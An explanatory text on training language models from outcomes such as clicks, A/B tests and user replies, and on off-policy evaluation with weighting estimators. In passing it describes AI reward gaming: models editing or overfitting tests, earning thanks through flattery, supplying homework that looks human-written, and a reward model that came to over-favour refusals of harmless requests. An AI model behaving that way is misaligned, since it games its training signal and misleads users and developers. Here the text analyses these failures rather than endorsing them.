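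| Passed software tests (correct code) | High where the tests are thorough | Seconds to minutes | Every attempt | Low | Easily, if it can edit the tests or write code that works only for them |
| Code still in place later (useful code) | Medium: people also leave bad code alone | Weeks to months | Once per accepted change | Medium: owners rewrite or abandon projects | With some difficulty: tangled code can survive because nobody dares touch it |
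| Resolved forecasts (accurate probabilities) | Very high | Days to years | Once per question | High for one question: a sound 70% forecast fails three times in ten | With difficulty, unless it picks the questions |
| Users' follow-up messages (a user who got help) | Medium: users may not notice a wrong answer | Seconds to minutes | Common, but most contain no verdict | High | Easily: flattery earns thanks |

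More data helps when outcomes are rare or noisy, but it can't make a signal a better measure of the goal. A million more clicks only improve the estimate of how often people click. More data of the same kind also can't fill the gap in the loan row, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

Passed tests rate well in most columns of the table, which is partly why training on checkable answers has spread so quickly. Developers have also trained models on resolved forecasts, which take longer to obtain but are harder to influence. Businesses have mostly trained language models on outcomes from the top of the table, where data are plentiful.

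### Meta's ad-text model

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that learned from records of clicks to write advertisements. The model is used in Text Generation, a tool for Facebook advertisers. An advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can send out up to five versions.

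The tool's first model, which Meta released in November 2023, learned by imitation. It was trained on existing advertisements rewritten to follow instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". A larger language model wrote these examples, and contractors wrote more for an improved version of the training set. The examples showed what a good advertisement was supposed to look like, but not which advertisements had worked.

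For that, the researchers used data from an older tool that lets advertisers enter several human-written texts for the same advertisement, while the picture, title and targeting rules stay the same. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 views. They then paired texts from the same advertisement and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

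They then fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in RLHF. Comparisons leave the constant in the reward undetermined, which is an advantage here. A restaurant's advertisement may draw far more clicks than an estate agent's, whatever the wording, but the effect of the business is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels out. The researchers also tried a model that predicted the click rate of a single text, and found it worse at ranking similar texts.

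On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks about 57% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and even a perfect model would score below 100% because recorded click rates vary by chance. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2%. If each has had only 2,000 views, the better one has the higher recorded rate little more than 60% of the time, so a perfect model would score no higher than that on such pairs. With 100,000 views each, the better text would have the higher recorded rate more than 99% of the time.

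The researchers then trained the language model to score well, using the RLHF objective minus α × length(y), where length(y) is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the text, and α is the penalty per token. They added this penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. If α were 0.01, a text with 30 extra tokens would need a score 0.3 higher to offset the penalty. Under Bradley-Terry, a text that scores 0.3 higher has a predicted 57% chance of drawing more clicks than the shorter text.

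Training reliably raised the texts' scores from the click-based reward model, but after a certain number of steps the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. To decide which version to keep, the researchers used a second reward model, fitted to different data, and a small set of human preference labels.

### What the ten-week trial measured

Meta tested the result, AdLlama, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, randomly assigning 17,217 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama and 17,632 to the improved imitation model. The main measure was each advertiser's click-through rate on advertisements meant to prompt an immediate action, taken over the ten weeks.

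Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those without it (p = 0.0296), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the trial is good evidence of an improvement but leaves its size uncertain. The 6.7% estimate adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click rate and other characteristics. Dividing all clicks by all views, without adjustment, gave a larger gap of 3.44% against 3.04%.

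Some of the gain may come from the number of variations advertisers created rather than from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, although they created no more advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so giving it more to choose from could improve results. This makes it harder to tell how much the model learned about writing, though it doesn't matter to a company deciding whether to release the model.

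Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too sparse and therefore too noisy. They call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that depends on the extra clicks leading to purchases about as often as other clicks do. Ad text that attracts people who don't intend to buy would also raise the click rate.

The trial measured what training on clicks added to imitation, because the control model had learned by imitation alone, without any reward. It did not test whether training on clicks works better than training on raters' judgments. A model trained on marketers' comparisons might have done better or worse than AdLlama.

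### Who saw each text

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in click rates within a pair directly to the text, because the two advertisements are otherwise identical. But the viewers may differ, since the delivery system chooses which eligible people see each text, even though both texts have the same targeting rules. The tool that produced the pairs also "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the most effective variation.

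Suppose frequent clickers click on 5% of the advertisements they see and the other eligible people click on 1%, whatever the wording. If frequent clickers make up 60% of text A's viewers and 40% of text B's, A's click rate is 3.4% and B's is 2.6%. The dataset would label A as preferred, although the texts are equally good. Millions more views from the same mix of viewers would make this wrong label more certain.

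A text's recorded rate can also stay too low if the system shows texts less often after a poor start, because a text that was unlucky at first gets few later views to correct its rate. Requiring 2,000 views for each text limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

Neither problem undermines the trial, because advertisers were randomly assigned to get AdLlama. The problems could have made the reward model worse, and cleaner pairs would then have produced a larger gain. The reward model may also have learned which texts help the delivery system find people who are likely to click. AdLlama's texts go through a delivery system too, so this would have raised click rates in the trial without making the text more persuasive to any particular reader. Meta would benefit from that, but a company that copied the texts into its own newsletter wouldn't.

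Choosing the text at random for a share of views would fix this. The two groups of viewers in that share would then differ only by chance, and more views would shrink the difference.

### What randomised tests contribute

Many companies have years of randomised A/B tests on file. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) describes an early use of such records for training. In *Causal Alignment*, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) trained language models on A/B test results to write email subject lines, which drew a higher click-through rate than subject lines written by people.

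Loghmani measured how much the randomisation helped, using data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same story on its readers. Sudhir (2026) reports in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* that the dataset contains 150,817 versions from 32,487 tests. Loghmani trained one model to predict which of two headlines from the same test got more clicks. To imitate a company that never runs tests, he kept one randomly chosen version from each test and trained another model to predict its click rate.

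Both models then ranked headlines from tests that neither had seen. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the model trained on pairs scored 0.82 and the model trained on single versions scored 0.74, so old logs without comparisons are still useful. The gap stayed about the same as the models grew larger. It doesn't measure the value of randomisation alone, because the single-version dataset also contained only about 26% as many headlines.

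The single-version model also partly learned the month-to-month changes in Upworthy's click rates. Loghmani could reduce this with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Choosing the penalty in the usual way, by how well the model predicted click rates on held-back data from the log, gave a value of 18,000, but a value of 50,000 ranked headlines best. The held-back data had the same monthly pattern, so learning that pattern improved the model's predictions on them. Only randomised pairs showed that the stronger penalty was better, so even a small number of A/B tests is valuable for checking a model trained on other data.

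Pairing records is not enough without randomisation. In another experiment, Loghmani paired answers to the same question on Academia Stack Exchange, a site where people vote on answers, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Questions and answers posted on Mondays tend to get higher scores, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a model on the modified data.

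A model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers, close to Monday's one-seventh share of the week. A model trained to favour the higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%. The greeting can't have earned any votes, because Loghmani added it after the voting. Pairing held the question fixed, as Meta's pairs held the picture fixed, but the day could still differ within a pair. If Loghmani had assigned the greeting at random, it would have been equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and training would not have taught the model to favour it.

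The same difficulty arises when a company trains a model on its past successes. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu tested a language model trained on the most successful emails an online wine retailer had sent in five years. Each email advertises one bottle, so some probably succeeded more because of the wine than the writing. In a randomised trial, the model's emails performed about as well as human ones and cost far less to produce. The article says the study's three trials drew on 27,500 subscribers and lasted two weeks each. The researchers used randomisation to test the model, although its training data had not come from randomised trials. They could judge the emails by projected profit, which is much closer to the retailer's goal than clicks are.

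Randomisation ensures that, apart from chance, the text caused any recorded difference, but it doesn't make the outcome a better measure of the real goal. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, standard training on A/B-tested headlines raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The word may well have drawn extra clicks in the tests, when few of the competing headlines used it. Those tests provide little evidence of how readers would respond if nearly half of a site's headlines used it.

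To address this, the researchers gave the model explicit hypotheses about why readers engage with a headline, such as curiosity about missing information. A reasoning model generated these from small batches of test results, and the researchers kept the ones that improved the output. Human judgements again served as a check on a model trained on clicks. Evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from standard training 31.5% of the time.

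Another answer is to keep testing. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) combines language models with adaptive experiments, which try headlines on live readers and send more traffic to those that do well. The model's predictions narrow the choice of headlines, and the results from live readers can still correct those predictions.

### Learning from users' replies

A conversation with a chatbot often leads to no recordable purchase or renewal. But users' replies, such as "that's not what I asked", arrive within seconds and cost nothing to collect. Researchers have been trying to turn them into rewards.

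*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own devices. After each action by the agent, a language model reads the action and what happened next, which may be the user's reply, a program's output or the result of a software test. The model then judges the action by voting +1, −1 or 0. The system collects several votes and uses the majority as the reward.

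A single number loses most of what a reply contains. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the vote is −1, but the message also explains what to do instead. The judge therefore checks each reply for a useful correction and writes any it finds as a short hint. Scored turns without a usable correction get only a vote. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the agent's model would then have been to write each token of its answer, and the main alternatives to that token. Training then raises the probability of the tokens that the hint made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely.

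The researchers tested this with three simulated users, all played by a larger language model, who gave the agent school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these wishes in their opening messages. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first answer met the user's wishes three times in a row.

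When all three users trained one shared model, training on votes and hints together took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two tools that store notes about the user instead of retraining the model took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user trained a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions and both note-taking tools took 15.1, so its advantage over them depended on sharing the model.

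These learning times are short, but the users' wishes were easy to detect. The student objected to bold type, numbered lists and boxed answers, the assistant objected to anything under 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". The simulated users also always complained when something was wrong, which real users often don't. Cursor has trained models on live use of its code editor, but the experiment with these three simulated users can't show how well the method would work on such data. Replies also measure whether the user is satisfied, not whether the outcome is good for them. A student who gets convincing homework without doing it is likely to be satisfied, so the agent learns to provide more of it.

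### What real users write back

Real follow-up messages contain much less feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers checked some of the neutral ones by hand, and about 86% of those were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

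They built a reward model from the rest. The sorting model gave each answer one of five labels based on the user's next message: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. It chose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another label. The researchers then looked for neutral messages close to a positive one on a similar subject and relabelled about 12,000 of them as positive. They discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 answers labelled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

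The reward model estimates the chance that an answer deserves more than 1, more than 2 and more than 3, and its score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3),

where y is the label. If the three chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected label. Since each label belongs to a single answer, the scores have no free constant and one can compare answers to different users. The scale still measures apparent satisfaction, however, and a score of 2.6 doesn't translate into a retention rate.

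The results on standard tests of reward models were mixed. The larger of the two versions chose the better answer 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional reward model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore style and length, it scored 69.7%, and the best of the other models scored 62.8%. With the number of records held constant, labels from ten times as many users produced better reward models.

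Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even when the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and correct the labels, which changed 572 labels, or about 0.3% of the final dataset. This raised the share of cases in which the smaller reward model scored a correct refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model favor refusals too often on harmless requests, which the researchers don't discuss. The share of those cases in which it scored the helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

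Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used complaints instead of looking for praise. They report that only 1–3% of users give explicit ratings such as a thumbs-up. They worked with almost 89,000 conversations from the same source as Peng and colleagues, of which about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In each training pair, the rejected answer was one that had displeased a user. To get the preferred answer, they showed the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and asked it for a better answer. They repeated this as the model improved.

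With a model of 7 billion parameters, DRIFT raised the score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, from 48.7 to 51.7. A competing method that kept the satisfactory answers as its preferred ones lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. Complaints seem to contain useful information, but no user saw the new answers, so the method assumes that they were better than the ones users complained about.

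Liu and colleagues had less success earlier in 2025, when they found users' replies to be a noisy training signal. According to Wang and colleagues, Liu's team generated improved answers where users had been dissatisfied and trained a model to imitate those answers. This helped somewhat on short tasks but brought only limited gains on WildBench. DRIFT may have done better because it also uses the failed answer as an example of what to avoid. Even so, a three-point gain is modest for a signal that is supposed to be abundant.

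### Where judgement comes back in

A user's follow-up message is an outcome rather than human feedback, because nobody asked the user for a rating. In all of these methods, a language model infers from the user's words whether the message counts for or against the answer, and that judgement is the reward.

A useful test is whether two clerks could fill in the field without judging the desk's reply. They would agree on whether a payment arrived in June, but might disagree on whether "fine, just cancel it then" was a complaint about the reply or only an instruction.

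The interpreting model also has no more information about the future than a human rater. If a customer answers the vague discount offer with "Great, I'll take it", the judge in OpenClaw-RL would presumably vote +1, even though the price will go back up after three months.

Errors of interpretation are less serious when they are random than when they depend on the reply. Suppose 70% of customers are truly satisfied with reply A and 60% with reply B. If the judge misreads one message in five at random, the recorded figures are 62% and 56%. A still comes out ahead, although the desk needs nearly three times as many records to be equally sure of it. Now suppose instead that customers who are satisfied with A tend to answer curtly, and the judge mistakes a fifth of them for dissatisfied but reads every answer to B correctly. A's recorded figure then falls to 56% while B's stays at 60%, and collecting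 more records would only make the desk more confident in the wrong choice.

The complaints about correct refusals are an example. Peng and colleagues corrected for them by asking a language model which refusals were justified, a question that no follow-up message could have settled. This left the decision about what a chatbot should refuse to the labelling model. The counts of satisfied and dissatisfied users also depend on the labeller. In DRIFT's data, GPT-4 applied criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so those ratings influenced labels for users who had never pressed either button. GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5% of conversations, while Peng and colleagues found it in 1% of messages. The samples and units differ, but the instructions to the two labelling models probably account for some of the gap.

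Methods that learn from users' replies also get no feedback on the last answer in a conversation, and better interpretation of replies can't supply it. People often leave without replying once they have what they wanted, as do some who have given up. This may partly explain why praise is scarce in WildChat.

The subscription desk can check its interpreter's votes against customer outcomes. It could score a year of old conversations and see whether customers with a vote of +1 stayed more often or asked for fewer refunds than those with −1. If they didn't, the votes were probably measuring politeness. When the next event is a passed test or a renewed subscription, the desk can record it directly, without the interpreter.

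## Estimating what the other decision would have produced

The desk can tell whether a customer renewed a subscription without anyone having to judge the outcome, but each line of its log shows what happened after only one of the two replies. The desk has to estimate the outcome of the other reply from customers who received it, and the estimate will be wrong if those customers were different to begin with.

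Suppose the desk's software offers the discount with probability 0.2 to people who use the service heavily and 0.8 to people who use it lightly, on the theory that light users need more persuading. After 1,000 requests to cancel, the log contains these results:

| | Stayed after a discount | Stayed without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy users** | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| **Light users** | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
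| **Everyone** | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The discount raises retention by 10 points in each group. In the bottom row, however, retention is 14 points lower with it, because four-fifths of the offers went to light users, who often leave whatever the desk replies. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The remedy is to let each customer stand in for similar customers who got the other reply. One heavy user in five received the discount, so each of them counts five times. Four light users in five received it, so each counts 1.25 times. If the desk had offered everyone the discount, the estimated retention rate would be

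(90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 70%.

For offering nobody the discount, the same method gives (320 × 1.25 + 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 60%. The discount now has a ten-point advantage, as it does within each group.

In general, write π for the new policy, π₀ for the logging policy, and xᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ for the situation, action and reward in record i. The estimate is

V_IPS = (1/n) × sum of wᵢ × rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

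The denominator is the recorded propensity. For the policy "always offer the discount", the numerator is 1 in records with a discount and 0 in the rest.

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, give a short proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated logs. Take one customer x and let r(x, a) be the expected reward after action a. The logging policy picks a with probability π₀(a | x), so the average weighted reward is

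sum over a of π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r(x, a) = sum over a of π(a | x) × r(x, a).

The propensity cancels, leaving the reward the new policy would earn from this customer. The proof doesn't require a model of why customers stay.

The method works only if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. If the desk had never offered heavy users the discount, light users would contribute 25 percentage points to the estimate for "always offer" and heavy users would contribute nothing. The estimate would be 25% instead of 70%, however long the log grew.

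The propensities also have to be right. A desk that wrongly assumed a propensity of 0.5 for everyone would give each record a weight of 2 and get 58% again. If staff favoured customers who sounded persuadable and didn't record it, they would cause a similar error that is harder to detect.

### How much evidence the weights leave

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate depend heavily on a few records. A common measure of the loss, which Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, is the effective sample size:

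ESS = (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²).

For "always offer", 100 records have a weight of 5, 400 have a weight of 1.25 and 500 have a weight of 0. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,125, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,125, or 320. This means the 1,000 records are roughly as informative as records of 320 customers treated under the new policy. The effective sample size is larger when the new policy is closer to the old one. If the new policy offered the discount to half of each group, it would be 640.

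The formula for the effective sample size doesn't use rewards, so the desk can calculate it on the day it makes the decisions, six months before the outcomes arrive. But a high value doesn't make the estimate correct: giving all 500 discount records the same weight produces an effective sample size of 500 and an incorrect estimate of 58%.

### Clipping, self-normalising and the doubly robust estimator

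Even with correct propensities, the estimated ten-point gap between "always offer" and "never offer" has a standard error of 6.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The error can be much larger in real logs, where an action with a propensity of 0.001 can get a weight of 1,000 and a single customer may determine the result.

The simplest remedy is to clip the weights at some maximum M:

V_clip = (1/n) × sum of min(M, wᵢ) × rᵢ.

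As a rule of thumb, Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M to the largest propensity divided by the smallest, which is 4 here. The estimates become 61% for always offering and 56% for never offering, so both are too low and the gap has halved. With M = 3, both are 52%. With M = 2, they are 43% and 48%, which wrongly favors never offering, as the raw rates did. Clipping reduces noise by giving less weight to records of rare actions, but here those records contain most of the evidence that the raw rates did not reflect.

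If rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate. London and Sandler point out that this makes clipping a cautious choice, because the policy will on average do at least as well as estimated. Clipping works best where extreme weights are rare. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied these methods to a pilot of an AI health coach. It clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

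Self-normalised weighting divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

V_SN = (sum of wᵢ × rᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ).

In the table the weights happen to add up to exactly 1,000, so self-normalising leaves the estimate unchanged. If chance had instead given the discount to 110 heavy users, and 99 of them had stayed, the plain estimate would rise to 74.5%, only because the software made more offers than expected. If everyone with a discount had stayed, the plain estimate would be 105%. In both cases the weights add up to 1,050, so the self-normalised estimates are 71% and 100%. Self-normalising introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

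The doubly robust estimator adds a model m(x, a) that predicts the reward of any action for any customer:

V_DR = (1/n) × sum of [ (sum over a of π(a | xᵢ) × m(xᵢ, a)) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The first part is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second part corrects it using the model's errors on the actions the desk took. Suppose a crude model ignores usage and predicts that 58% of customers will stay after a discount. Heavy users in the log stayed more often than that, and their weighted errors add 16 points. Light users stayed less often, and their weighted errors subtract 4, so the estimate is 58 + 16 − 4 = 70%.

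The estimator also works after the opposite mistake. If the desk uses the wrong propensity of 0.5 but its model correctly predicts 90% for heavy users and 50% for light ones, the errors in each group cancel and the estimate is again 70%. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is still correct when only one of the two, the propensities or the model, is wrong. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 58%.

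| Method | Estimated gain from the discount | Standard error of the gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 10 points | 6.4 | Very noisy when weights are large |
| Clipping at 4 | 5 points | 5.4 | Biased, most of all for policies that rely on rare actions |
| Self-normalised | 10 points | 3.6 | Slightly biased in small logs |
| Doubly robust, with an accurate model | 10 points | 3.3 | Someone has to build the model, and a bad one can add noise |

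### Counterfactual risk minimisation

These methods estimate the value of a given policy. Swaminathan and Joachims show that using them to learn a policy, by estimating the value of every candidate and keeping the best, fails in two ways.

One problem depends on how the desk records its results. Suppose it records a loss of 1 for each customer who left and 0 for each who stayed, and looks for the policy with the lowest weighted loss. A flexible enough policy can give every customer in the log the reply they didn't receive. All its weights are then zero, so its estimated loss is zero, the best possible score, even though the log contains no evidence about how it would perform. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale losses to run from −1 to 0, which makes zero the worst possible score. Counting a retained customer as a reward of 1 has the same effect.

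The other problem is that luck can make a policy look better than it is. If 100 policies would each keep 60% of customers, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate will be between 72% and 73% on average. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also favours policies unlike the logging policy, because their larger weights make their estimates noisier.

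Counterfactual risk minimisation subtracts a penalty for this noise. Written in terms of rewards, it chooses the policy that maximises

V_clip(π) − λ × √(Var(π) / n),

where Var(π) is the variance of the clipped, weighted rewards and λ sets the size of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the estimate. If one policy has an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 5 points, and another has 66% with a standard error of 1, then λ = 2 gives them scores of 60% and 64%. The method picks the second.

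A theorem motivates the penalty. With probability at least 1 − γ, the true loss of every policy in the set is at most

estimated loss + √(18 × Var × Q / n) + 15 × M × Q / (n − 1),

where Q grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different policies. For "always offer" considered alone, with γ = 0.05 and M = 5, the 1,000 records guarantee a retention rate of at least −14%, which is no guarantee at all. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the guarantee is 65%. An ordinary 95% interval from the 1,000 records would run from about 61% to 79%, but it relies on an approximation and covers only one policy chosen in advance. The theorem is more useful for showing that a learner should penalise variance than for certifying a particular policy.

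To test the idea, Swaminathan and Joachims used four datasets in which each item has several correct labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the data and labeled items by sampling from its probabilities. The log recorded how many labels were wrong on each item, but not which ones. Their algorithm, POEM, learned a new policy from this log. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item on new data over ten runs.

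| Policy | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14) | TMC (22) | LYRL (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Learned without the variance penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| Learned with it (POEM) | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Trained on the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

The penalty improved results by a statistically significant amount on all four datasets, though the improvement on LYRL was tiny. With a second optimisation method, the penalty helped more on Scene, where errors fell from 1.519 to 1.143. Most of the gain over the logging policy came from the weighting rather than the penalty. Learning from the correct labels was far better still, which gives an idea of how much information is lost when a log records only one result per case.

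POEM also depended on randomness in the logging policy. Its improvement shrank as the researchers made that policy more predictable. When the policy was almost deterministic, POEM only matched the results of always choosing the logging policy's most probable answer. The tests were favourable in other respects, since the propensities were exact and no customers were involved.

London and Sandler found a simpler penalty, the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's. It did about as well as the variance penalty, took less computation, and still worked when they had to estimate the logging policy from the log. Like RLHF's KL penalty, it keeps the new policy near a starting point, in this case so that the policy favors decisions the log has evidence about.

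### What a log can certify before deployment

Off-policy evaluation uses one policy's data to assess another. Under the conditions above, the desk can use its log to estimate, within a margin of error, what share of the same kind of customers a new policy would have kept. The estimate doesn't cover replies the desk never sent, or a market in which a competitor has since halved its price. It also misses reactions to the policy as a whole. If every customer who asks to cancel gets a discount, people may start asking to cancel to get one.

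In a live randomised test, the desk would send each reply to half of 1,000 new customers. The estimated gap between the replies would have a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.3 for the doubly robust estimate from the old log. The errors are close because a log with known propensities is effectively a randomised test with uneven odds. The log's outcomes are already in, and the desk can use it to assess any number of policies, including some it wouldn't want to try on customers.

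The live test needs neither stored propensities nor a model, and it measures how today's customers respond. It is also the better check on a policy that the desk has picked from many candidates, because the log used to pick the policy can't also give an unbiased estimate of its performance. Swaminathan and Joachims held back a quarter of their log for choosing settings. In practice, companies tend to alternate between learning from logs and running live tests. London and Sandler describe a streaming service that trains a policy on its logs and runs A/B tests, which then produce the logs for the next round.

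### When the quantity is a human rating

The weighting formula works equally well when the reward is a rating. It then estimates the average rating people would have given the new policy's decisions. As a guide to later outcomes, this estimate has the same weaknesses as the ratings themselves.

Ratings pose their own difficulties because they often arrive only once, at the end of a long session, and depend on moods and tastes that the log doesn't record. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with four Parkinson's patients who had brain-stimulating implants. A program adjusted the stimulation's strength every two seconds for more than ten minutes. Half of the final score came from the patient's satisfaction rating, and the rest came from measurements of hand speed and tremor.

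The program also had an automatic reward, based on a brain signal and battery use. Across the six policies tested on each patient, its correlation with the final score was between −0.28 and −0.60. The researchers say the correlation is negative because the automatic reward consists only of penalties, but shifting all the values below zero doesn't change a correlation. Unless they used the sizes of the penalties and ignored their minus signs, policies with better automatic rewards tended to get worse final scores. Six policies per patient are too few to establish this, but the result is a reason to doubt that the automatic reward can replace asking the patient.

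Gao and colleagues spread each final score over the individual steps, giving similar situations similar values, and then applied standard estimators. In a second experiment, they used four years of logs from 1,148 students to predict how well four tutoring policies would do in the fifth year. The "human" score was the gain between two exams, which is an outcome, since nobody rated the tutor. For the weighting estimator, spreading the scores reduced the average error from 0.77 to 0.57 and raised the rank correlation with the actual results from 0.4 to 0.8, but it didn't improve the results of choosing the policy with the highest estimate. The fifth year had only 140 students, about 35 per policy, so the actual results were noisy.

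Many users also leave no rating. The health-coaching evaluation fitted a second model to estimate the chance that a user would rate a given turn, and weighted each rating by the inverse of that chance. If talkative users rate twice as often as quiet ones, each quiet user's rating should count double. This can't correct for users who skip the rating because they are unhappy, unless something else in the log indicates that they are unhappy.

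Ratings can make weighting unnecessary. As Landesberg and Narayan note, a new language model can easily write fresh replies to old messages, and raters can judge those replies directly.

### Large catalogues and written replies

Weighting works for the desk because the desk chooses between only two replies. When a logging policy chooses among thousands of items, most appear in the log rarely or never. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that this causes substantial bias as well as noise.

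It also reports, as does *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025), that with many actions a better estimator may not help much, because the training algorithm fails to find the policy with the highest estimated value. One likely reason is that a record's influence on training is proportional to the probability the policy currently gives the recorded action. If early training makes a good action improbable, later records of its success barely change the policy.

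*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses an objective that is easier to optimise. It trains a language model to imitate logged conversations, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. In its simplest form, this method changes the desk's policy very little, because it copies the logging policy's habits along with its successes. If the desk imitates every reply after which the customer stayed, it copies 90 discounts and 320 refusals for heavy users. The new policy offers the discount to 22% of heavy users instead of 20%, and to 83% of light users instead of 80%. Overall retention would rise from 65.0% to 65.3%, whereas always offering the discount would raise it to 70%. The paper reports large gains on question-answering tasks, but language models judged the results.

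Written replies are the extreme case of a large set of actions, because two models rarely produce the same text. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the weight of a reply as the product of the ratios for its tokens. A reply of 300 tokens has a weight of about 380 if the new model makes each token 2% more likely than the old one did, and about 0.002 if it makes each token 2% less likely.

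Landesberg and Narayan collected replies to 4,961 real user prompts from Llama 3.3 70B, which served as the logging policy, and from four other policies: the same model run again, the same model with different instructions, a larger model, and a model told to be unhelpful. They treated scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 as the truth. For the three policies that differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was below 1% of the records. Even for the rerun of the same model it was 26%, when it should have been 100%, so the calculated token probabilities were also unreliable.

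The researchers then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The resulting estimates put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Smoothing had made the weights nearly equal, and equal weights reproduce the logging policy's average whatever the new policy is. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage, since only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were of a kind typical of the new policies. By their formula, 19% coverage alone would only about double the standard error. They report that it grew 24 to 61 times, so most of the increase must come from how unevenly the logged replies match those of the new policies.

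Writing fresh replies and scoring them with a cheap judge, adjusted to agree with GPT-5, ordered 94% of pairs of policies correctly. Adding the logged data through a doubly robust estimator did not improve this. But the adjusted judge scored the unhelpful model 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new policy against 50 to 200 true scores. Collecting them takes minutes if the true score is GPT-5's opinion, but if it is retention, the desk has to send the new replies to 50 to 200 customers and wait, which amounts to a small live test.

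*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares replies by meaning instead of exact wording. It converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, then chooses weights that make the old replies resemble the new model's replies as closely as possible. These weights replace wᵢ in the correction part of the doubly robust formula. An old reply offering "three months at 30% off" can then provide evidence about a new reply offering "30% off your next three bills", even if the new model would never produce the first wording.

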